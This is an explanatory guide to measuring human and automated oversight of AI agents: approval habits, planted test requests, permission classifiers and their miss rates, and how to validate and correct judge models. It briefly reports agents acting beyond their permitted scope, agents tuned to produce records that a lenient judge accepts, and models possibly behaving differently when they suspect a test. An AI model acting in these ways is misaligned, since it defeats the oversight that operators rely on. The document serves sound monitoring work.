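As users gained experience, they chose automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

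The two trends don't establish this, though it is plausible. Both are averages over all sessions, so the extra interruptions may not have come in the automatically approved sessions. People who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed beginners towards approving each action.

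An interruption is weak evidence that someone caught a mistake, because people interrupt Claude for different reasons. In 32% of cases, they supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. When Claude stopped on its own, it offered a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and sought approval or confirmation in only 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic concedes that Claude may not have asked at the right moments.

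Fewer interventions can be a good sign if there is separate evidence that the work improved. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

In the study's API sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%).

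Claude produced all these labels, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. When staff manually checked data they were allowed to inspect, Claude's labels of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but its labels of human involvement were sometimes wrong. For example, what looked like a user's message might only be text that the agent was moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

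The figures also come from only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Agents that make many calls per task are overrepresented, and some of the riskiest calls were probably tests. An operator would most want to know how many of the roughly 8,000 irreversible calls had a person involved, but this can't be worked out from the percentages because they are separate averages.

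Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on several plans would by default replace most approval prompts with a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action. By 12 November, this was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The share of sessions without manual approval now depends largely on that default, so it is no longer a useful sign of users' trust.

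### Escalation precision and recall

The company needs to know whether the right decisions reach a person. Escalation recall is the share of writes outside the agent's mandate that the agent or a check referred to a person before execution. Escalation precision is the share of approval requests that needed a person's decision. Reviewer time is the number of requests multiplied by the average time per decision.

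| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation recall | 90 ÷ 150 | 60% |
| Refusal rate, a low estimate of precision | 90 ÷ 1,200 | 7.5% |
| Reviewer time | 1,200 × 20 seconds | 6.7 hours |

The refusal rate underestimates precision because some approved requests were worth making, such as one to pay $230 more for the only flight that reaches the meeting in time. To calculate precision, the company would check the 1,110 approved writes against its mandate rules, since any write the rules already allowed didn't need a request.

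At the current rate, reviewers spend about four and a half minutes for each write they refuse. The company could raise recall to 100% by asking reviewers about all 10,000 writes, but this would take them about 56 hours a month, and they would probably read each request less carefully.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software escalated everything, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the percentages don't predict what would happen at the company. The simulation does show how software can have perfect recall, escalating every dangerous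 action, while the reviewer still lets many of them through.

An agent's questions can be scored in a similar way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), each test task contains "blockers", gaps that the agent can fill by asking a simulated person. Precision is the share of its questions that are relevant to a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. The benchmark combines them as

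Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Suppose a rebooking task has three blockers. The agent asks four questions, and two of them resolve one blocker each. Its precision is 50% (two of four questions), its recall is 67% (two of three blockers), and its Ask-F1, which combines the two, is 57%. An agent that asked fifty questions might resolve all three blockers, but its low precision would lower its score. An operator can run this test only on prepared tasks, because in ordinary use nobody has a list of the questions the agent should have asked.

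### Approving by habit

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the August article. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to disagree with it, though they may have been correcting its approach rather than preventing harm.

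Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users had at some point either worked with the checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands.

The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in the script. Prompts should show the effect of an action, so the travel agent should show "arrives Thursday 09:20, meeting starts 10:00" instead of a flight number.

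### Planting faulty requests

A company can test whether reviewers read requests by planting some that they should refuse. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries. Anthropic tried the method on 1,053 paid testers in a coding study run in a test environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

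Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although testers who got through that many prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. None of the testers had a project of their own to protect, so people at work might do better. But even if people at work refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

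The travel company could run its own test like this:

1. Copy past requests and change one detail in each, such as the date, the fare or whose booking it is, so that a reviewer should refuse it.
2. Send 50 of these through the usual queue at random times, including busy afternoons.
3. Make sure that a planted request can't run if someone approves it.
4. Leave the 50 out of the ordinary counts, since they would raise the refusal rate.

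Suppose reviewers refuse 45 of the 50, a catch rate of 90%. If they catch real faults at the same rate, their 90 refusals of real faulty requests are 90% of the total. They therefore received about 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 such requests and approved about ten.

Those ten writes were formally authorised, but if the company counts them as unauthorised, the number of unauthorised writes that ran rises from 60 to 70, or from 0.61% to 0.71% of executed writes. This estimate depends heavily on the catch rate. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment, the same 90 refusals would imply about 660 faulty requests, more than half of all requests received.

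The estimate of ten is rough. With only 50 planted requests, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 79% and 96%, implying about four to 24 wrongly approved writes. The estimate also depends on all 90 refusals being correct and on the planted faults being as hard to spot as real ones. If the company plants only absurd requests, such as a flight to the wrong continent, it will overestimate its reviewers' catch rate.

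For faults taken from past cases, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends having people judge each case with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. This separates faults that nobody could have seen in the request from those that people missed because they were busy. If the load is too high, the paper suggests slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed canaries with a break, a change of task or retraining, which is also a good way to keep staff from treating the test as a trap.

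### Classifiers that replace prompts

Some developers have handed most approvals to a second AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model is a classifier that doesn't check reads and edits inside the user's project. It checks riskier actions first with a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then with slower reasoning about anything flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

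Anthropic reports that an early version of its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. At that rate, the travel company would have about 40 false blocks in 10,000 writes. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

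In the experiment with paid testers, a later version of auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they stopped. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. That comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages don't cover unflagged sessions.

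Other companies have published figures on how rarely their classifiers interrupt people. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that the classifier in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. Only about 7% of chats are interrupted, because the agent can often use the classifier's explanation to find a safer route. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex. A separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex works. These features save people time, but a classifier that allowed everything would interrupt nobody, so operators also need to know a classifier's miss rate.

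Miss rates were much higher in an outside test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on tasks such as cleaning up old files and cancelling jobs. During the original runs, the agents' classifiers approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside the permitted scope. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the classifier allowed it.

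The researchers then submitted the same actions again, with and without a sentence stating the permitted scope:

| Classifier | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error. It also helped the agents, which proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope included. This is a good reason for the travel company to give the classifier the written mandate as well as the employee's message.

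Looking only at a classifier's miss rate can give the false impression that it has improved. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's classifier a more capable model, its misses fell from ten to one out of 24. But the new model had refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because the tests contained different kinds of mistakes. Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the out-of-scope actions broke an unwritten rule. Yang and colleagues deliberately used ambiguous tasks, and their scope statements were complete, while a real company's may not be. So a classifier may be far better than a tired person at spotting a destructive command, but still lack the information to determine that the employee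 meant only her own files.

### Approving each action or monitoring the run

Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, which it says "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It prefers to ask whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters. The experiment with paid testers supports Anthropic's objection to requiring approvals, since approving an action without reading it provides no protection.

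*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval as a process in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, gives a person structured information and continues only after an explicit, recorded decision. It also acknowledges that approving individual actions is already proving difficult. Some actions finish before anyone can intervene. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, so an employee who checks after a minute may still be able to reverse a flight change, but she can't recall an email to a client.

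After a hundred good bookings, someone monitoring an agent may stop paying attention and miss a bad one, just as someone approving each booking may. Mitchell and colleagues draw on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to take over when it fails.

Anthropic's February study counted interruptions but didn't measure how many problems people missed. The travel company could measure this by planting faults in runs as well as in requests. For example, the agent could start rebooking the wrong employee's trip in a test account. The company would record whether anyone stopped it, how long that took, and whether it happened before the agent made its first irreversible change. Reid and colleagues say reviewers also need the authority to pause the agent, revoke its access and roll back its actions, so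 the test should include those steps too.

Approving a plan is a compromise. The travel agent could present both flights, the hotel and the total cost together, and the employee would make one decision. Seeing the bookings together rather than separately would make it easier for her to notice that the trip doesn't suit her. But the plan can't cover everything. If the last seat sells before the agent books it, the agent needs either a rule for choosing another flight or a new approval.

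Anthropic benefits when customers let its agents run longer, but it still recommends human review of Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. The disagreement is therefore mostly about routine actions. If the company kept its 6.7 hours of review but used them only for the month's 400 irreversible writes, reviewers would have a full minute for each. Other bad writes would run unless a rule or classifier stopped them, and someone would have to notice them in time to undo them.

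## Finding the error rate of the instruments

The company can have people label a sample of tasks and compare their labels with the judge model's, to estimate how many of its 400 flags are right and how many departures it missed among the month's other 4,600 tasks. The same method works for rule checks, which can be too strict or have gaps.

### Labelling a sample

The sample has to include unflagged tasks. People who review only the flags will learn how many are wrong, but nothing about what the judge missed. The company could do it like this:

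1. Draw tasks at random from the flagged and unflagged groups, and shuffle them together.
2. Give two people the written definition of a departure and each task's action record, but hide the judge's label.
3. Have both people label every task independently, and calculate how often they agree before they discuss anything.
4. Settle the disagreements and compare the judge's labels with the settled ones.

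Hiding the label matters because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this flaw in its own check of a judge, where the labelling form showed the judge's verdict.

*Skill Coverage* (2026) first compares people with each other, then compares the judge with people, and only then freezes the judge's instructions. If two careful readers can't apply the definition consistently, there is no settled answer for the judge to match. A company that rewrites the instructions after seeing the judge's mistakes needs a fresh sample, because the new instructions will probably do better on the old sample than on other tasks.

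The company also has to decide what the labellers may see. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 records using exactly the information the judge had. This isolates the judge's own mistakes, but the record may leave out some of what the employee wanted, so the company should also ask the employee about some of the tasks.

Simple agreement can look better than it is when problems are rare. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations as having a defect or not, and agreed on 72 of them, or 90%. But one found 15 defects and the other nine, and two people who scattered that many labels at random would agree 74.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

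κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.900 − 0.742) ÷ (1 − 0.742) = 0.61.

In seven of the eight disagreements, one reader caught a real defect that the other missed. Human labels are therefore imperfect too, and a judge compared with a single reader may look more sensitive than it is. Other disagreements come from the definition, as many of those over reversibility labels probably did.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

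Suppose people label 100 of the 400 flagged tasks and 460 of the 4,600 unflagged ones. They confirm 40 of the flags and find four departures among the unflagged tasks. Each flagged task in the sample stands for four in the month, and each unflagged task stands for ten, so the estimate for the whole month is:

| | Departure | No departure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 4,560 | 4,600 |
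| Total | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of real departures that the judge flags: 160 ÷ 200 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of other tasks that it leaves unflagged: 4,560 ÷ 4,800 = 95%.
- Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flags that are right: 160 ÷ 400 = 40%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged tasks that really are fine: 4,560 ÷ 4,600 = 99.1%.

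Without scaling up, the 560 labels would give a sensitivity of 40 ÷ 44, or 91%, and a specificity of 456 ÷ 516, or 88%. Both figures are wrong because the sample contains far too many flagged tasks.

If a judge correctly passes 95% of good tasks, most of its flags can still be wrong, because good tasks outnumber departures by 24 to one. If half the tasks were departures, 94% of the same judge's flags would be right. Public test sets are often close to that balance. In the five labelled sets that *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists, between 41% and 53% of the records are unsafe. A vendor's precision figure from such a test is therefore a poor predictor of how many flags will be right in a company where departures are rare.

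### Correcting the raw rate

The judge's raw rate is 8% and the estimated true rate is 4%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out the general relation between the two rates for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978).

Let *p* be the share of tasks the judge flags, π the true share of departures, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Flags come from departures that the judge catches and from good tasks that it flags by mistake:

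*p* = *Se* × π + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − π).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in π gives

*p* = π × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*),

and solving for π gives

π = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

For the company, the formula gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%, or 200 tasks. The company already had this month's figure from the labels, so the formula is useful in later months, when there is a new count of flags and the company doesn't want to label another 560 tasks.

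*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to judge models and shows when the raw rate is too high or too low. For the company's judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true rate is exactly 20%.

When departures are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. Here is the corrected figure for the same 400 flags and a sensitivity of 80%:

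| Specificity | Corrected rate | Departures |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 0 |
| 93% | 1.4% | 68 |
| 94% | 2.7% | 135 |
| 95% | 4.0% | 200 |
| 96% | 5.3% | 263 |
| 97% | 6.5% | 325 |
| 99% | 8.9% | 443 |

A one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 65 tasks. Sensitivity matters much less here. If sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 231 tasks, and at 90% it would be 176.

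The share of tasks flagged also sets a minimum for specificity. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* applied this reasoning to Slovakia's mass testing programme. Even if every positive result were false, the false-positive rate could not exceed the share of people who tested positive. Since the judge flagged 8% of tasks, its specificity that month was at least 92%, provided it did no worse than chance. A lower value would make the corrected rate negative.

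Impossible results occur in practice. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores came out above 100%. In one of the datasets in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, specificity depended on just three labels, and three of the four corrected values fell below zero. Some researchers clip such values to 0% or 100%, but the company should instead treat them as a sign that its sensitivity and specificity are too uncertain or don't fit the tasks.

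### An audit that finds nothing

If the company had labelled only 300 unflagged tasks and found no departures, the judge could still be missing some. If 1% of unflagged tasks were departures, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Under the rule of three, if an event doesn't occur in *n* independent cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the rule for complications they haven't yet seen, when the sample is larger than 30.

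With *n* = 300, the limit is 1%, or 46 of the 4,600 unflagged tasks. If the judge caught 160 departures and missed 46, its sensitivity would be 78%, even though the audit appeared to show 100%. To bring the limit down to ten missed departures, the company would have to label about 1,400 unflagged tasks and find no departures.

### Tasks, tool calls and rare actions

The judge labels whole tasks, so the company should sample tasks rather than tool calls, which would favour long tasks. Suppose 4,500 tasks have eight calls each and 500 have 28, which makes 50,000 calls. If 3% of the short tasks and 13% of the long ones are departures, there are 135 + 65 = 200 departures, or 4% of tasks. But those tasks contain 2,900 of the 50,000 calls, so a random sample of calls would put the rate at about 5.8%. The company could correct this by dividing each sampled call's weight by the number of calls in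 its task.

The authorisation check labels individual writes, so its error rate is a rate per write. However, writes in the same task tend to go wrong together. If the company labels ten writes from each of 50 tasks, it gets much less information than it would from 500 independent writes. The usual approximation divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of writes per task and ρ is the correlation between writes in the same task. With ρ = 0.5, the 500 writes give about as much information as 91 independent ones.

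The company can instead resample whole tasks, which doesn't require guessing ρ. It draws 50 tasks at random from its 50, allowing repeats, recalculates the error rate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

The company also has to measure sensitivity in the same unit as the rate it corrects. Reviewers of the coffee-ordering agent identified nine recurring problems in one batch of conversations, and the automatic checks caught two of them, so the checks' sensitivity, counted by problem, was 22%. *Catching One in Five* acknowledges that this figure can't properly correct a rate per conversation, because one recurring problem may affect a few conversations or dozens.

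Rare, serious actions need a larger share of the sample. Only 400 of the company's 10,000 writes are irreversible, so a random sample of 500 would include about 20 of them. The company could instead label 200 irreversible writes and 300 others. Suppose people find that the authorisation check mislabelled six irreversible writes and three others:

| Group | Writes | Labelled | Each stands for | Wrong labels found | Estimated total |
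|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 400 | 200 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| All others | 9,600 | 300 | 32 | 3 | 96 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | | 9 | 108 |

The weighted error rate is 108 ÷ 10,000, or 1.1%, whereas the unweighted rate is nine errors in 500 labels, or 1.8%. The company learns that the check is wrong on about 3% of irreversible writes, which a plain random sample could hardly have shown. But the overall figure is less certain, because one more error among the ordinary writes would add 32 to the weighted total.

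### Errors in the validation sample itself

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. The estimated number of missed departures depends on just four cases in the sample of 560 tasks. Finding four in 460 is compatible with about 11 to 102 missed departures in the month, so the judge's sensitivity could plausibly be between 61% and 94%.

An example from medicine shows how much a few labels can matter. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) examines a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave a false positive for one of 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors gives a rate of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be close to zero or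 higher than the raw 5.3%. One more false positive among the 32 would have made the estimate negative.

If *n* is the number of tasks the judge has labelled, *m*₁ the number of departures in the validation sample and *m*₀ the number of other tasks in it, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − π)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + π² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

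The three terms in the brackets are the uncertainty in the flag rate, in specificity and in sensitivity. Suppose the company has collected 100 known departures and 400 tasks without departures over several earlier months. For the current month, the formula gives a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 7%, or about 50 to 350 departures. Uncertainty in specificity accounts for 86% of the variance in the brackets. Labelling another 1,200 tasks without departures would narrow the interval to one from 2% to 6%, while labelling another 300 departures would barely change it.

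Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot, for example with ten cases of each type, to decide which type needs more labels. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval less than ten percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to compare two chatbots, but it is too wide to be useful for a rate of 4%.

Labelling a sample of the current month's tasks is more precise than carrying old error rates forward. For a similar amount of work, the sample of 560 gives an interval of roughly 150 to 270 departures, compared with 50 to 350 using the old rates. Carrying the rates forward saves labour only if the company reuses them for several months, and they may not stay accurate for that long.

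### How accurate judge models are

Recent tests of judges on agents' records vary widely, partly because they ask different questions:

| Study | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* | Whether an agent took a listed forbidden action, 100 records | Judge and person agreed on 97% |
| Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Whether a phone agent finished its task, 931 records | Judges were right on 76% to 91%; pairs of people agreed on 88% |
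| *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) | Whether an agent respected safety limits, 160 records | Two people agreed on 80%; the judge matched 85% of their agreed labels |

The 97% agreement is encouraging, because the judge, Claude Opus 5.5, is a recent model and the person labelled the records without seeing its answers. But its task was easier than that of the travel company's judge. It looked for actions the researchers had specified in advance, and it could use before-and-after snapshots of the system. Overall agreement also combines the two error rates. If 20 of the 100 records contained a forbidden action and the judge missed three of them but made no other errors, agreement would still be 97%, but sensitivity would be 85%.

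Judges seem to agree with human labellers more when the questions are narrow. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge decided whether an agent had met specific subgoals, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 against human labellers. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), another judge sorted an agent's steps into broad categories such as "planning" and "reasoning", and kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.43. The samples are small and the judges differ, so the wording of the question may not explain the whole gap. Still, the company would be wise to ask its judge "Does she land at least three hours before the meeting?" as well as "Does this trip serve her purpose?"

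A judge also needs to see what happened. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took 193 correct records of agents working with simulated patient files and made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six judge models then labelled the originals and the copies. The table covers errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged:

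| What the judge saw | How much more often it flagged the faulty copy than the original | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | No more often | 54% |
| Tool calls as well | 46 percentage points | 39% |
| Tool responses as well | 81 points | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 81 points | 6% |

Tool responses affected false alarms the most, but many logging systems omit them by default. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall and made judges worse at spotting misreported medical values. In a review of 40 "safe" verdicts, nine explanations acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's file.

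When given the full record, the six judges caught 71% to 96% of the errors and flagged 1% to 14% of the correct records. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of real records contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's flags would be right, or 63% if 5% did. The judges were fairly small open models, so the best current ones may do better, but a smaller share of their flags would also be right when errors are rarer.

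Adding more judges helped less than adding a rule-based checker. Combining all six judges raised the gap between faulty and correct records only from 0.81, for the best single judge, to about 0.85, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. The checker alone caught 71% of the errors, including every skipped blood test but none of the wrong medical codes. Together, the checker and a majority of the judges caught 97%. The study can't show how many false alarms the checker would add, because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct records.

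Sometimes the judge detects a problem, but the reported results don't reflect it. In 100 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, the automatic gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen formula can't correct that figure, because the gate raised no flags. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. Its scoring form had no category for errors in the shopping cart or in order confirmation, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice", and the gate didn't use the judge's scores. A validation sample should therefore test every step from the judge's reading of a conversation to the number on the company's dashboard.

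### Why a validated instrument stops working

The correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate as in the validation sample. A change in how common departures are doesn't break this assumption. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the share of correct answers and found that the correction's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points. A change in the kind of work the judge evaluates is more likely to break the assumption.

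A new agent version is the most likely cause of a change in a judge's error rates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the same judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result that favoured the wrong model. Fiedler recommends checking the index for each model before trusting any corrected figure.

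Suppose the travel agent's next version writes shorter summaries, and the judge's specificity falls from 95% to 93%. The true rate stays at 4%, but the judge now flags 9.9% of tasks. If the company still used the old specificity to correct this figure, it would get 6.6% and might withdraw a version that is no worse than the last.

Changes to the tools can have the same effect. If the airline's system stops returning the full itinerary after a booking, the judge loses evidence it relied on. In Ghafouri's experiment, removing the tool responses raised false alarms from 7% to 39%.

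Training or tuning an agent against the judge is harder to detect, because the figures improve. Wang and colleagues trained phone agents using judges to provide the reward, and the agents trained with more accurate judges performed better. An agent can earn the reward by doing the task or by producing records that a lenient judge accepts. Suppose tuning removes 120 of the 160 departures that the company's judge used to catch and none of the 40 that it missed. Eighty departures remain, and the judge catches only half of them. The company would estimate 48 if it still used the old sensitivity of 80%. It should keep some human labels out of any tuning, including informal changes to the agent's prompt.

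Test tasks can also distort the figures. If engineers run 250 test tasks in the month, half with planted faults, and nobody separates them from real tasks, the departure rate rises from 4% to 6.2%. If the judge catches all the planted faults because they are obvious, its measured sensitivity also rises, from 80% to 88%. The action record should mark each test task when it starts, in a field the agent can't read.

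The agent shouldn't see that field because some models behave differently when they suspect a test, as UK AISI's researchers thought Claude Opus 5.5 might have done. A low departure rate in a test account may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in real bookings. Validation on real records largely avoids this problem, since people choose and label the tasks after the agent has finished. Planting errors in copies of finished records, as Ghafouri did, also avoids it, although the planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

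*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) calls for continued monitoring after deployment because agents' behaviour can shift with their users, surroundings and goals. It also says that methods for measuring this drift over long periods are largely unexplored. The company can at least keep two labelled sets. One is a fixed set of old records, which it runs through the judge again whenever the judge's model or instructions change. The other is a small random sample of new tasks, which people label every month. If the judge's accuracy falls on the new tasks but not on the old records, the likely cause is a change in the agent, its tools or the requests people make.

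## Setting limits and alarms from the measurements

The invented company now knows that 60 unauthorised writes ran in the month, that about 200 tasks did not match what the employee meant, and roughly how far off those figures could be. It still has to decide which writes the agent may make on its own, and how bad a month must be before someone takes the agent offline. Measuring severity and consistency helps with these decisions. Severity is how much harm an action does if it is wrong. Consistency is whether the agent behaves similarly when it repeats a task or gets the same request in slightly different words.

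Severity levels need to be written down, as the mandate's rules do. The company might rate a mistake low if someone can fix it within an hour for under €100, high if it loses more than €1,000, exposes personal data or makes an employee miss the event she travelled for, and medium if it falls in between. The rating should reflect the harm a wrong action could reasonably be expected to cause, because an email quoting the wrong fee is just as bad a mistake if the client never reads it.

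### The Princeton study of reliability

Researchers at Princeton University have measured consistency along with several related properties. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
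|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | The agent uses the same kinds of action in each run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | It takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost and time vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when, say, date formats change |
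| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy holds up when someone rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to the actual result, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks break a rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | The tasks that do break one cause little harm |

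If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Over five runs, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the metric has to be read alongside accuracy. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85.

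The travel company could run 20 past requests five times each in a test account. Suppose 14 requests succeed every time, four succeed four times and two succeed three times. The agent then succeeds in 92 of 100 runs, but only 70% of the requests succeed in all five runs, and its outcome consistency is 0.78. An agent that always failed the same two requests and always completed the other 18 would be slightly less accurate, at 90%, but much easier to manage, because the company could send those two kinds of trip to a person and let the agent handle the rest.

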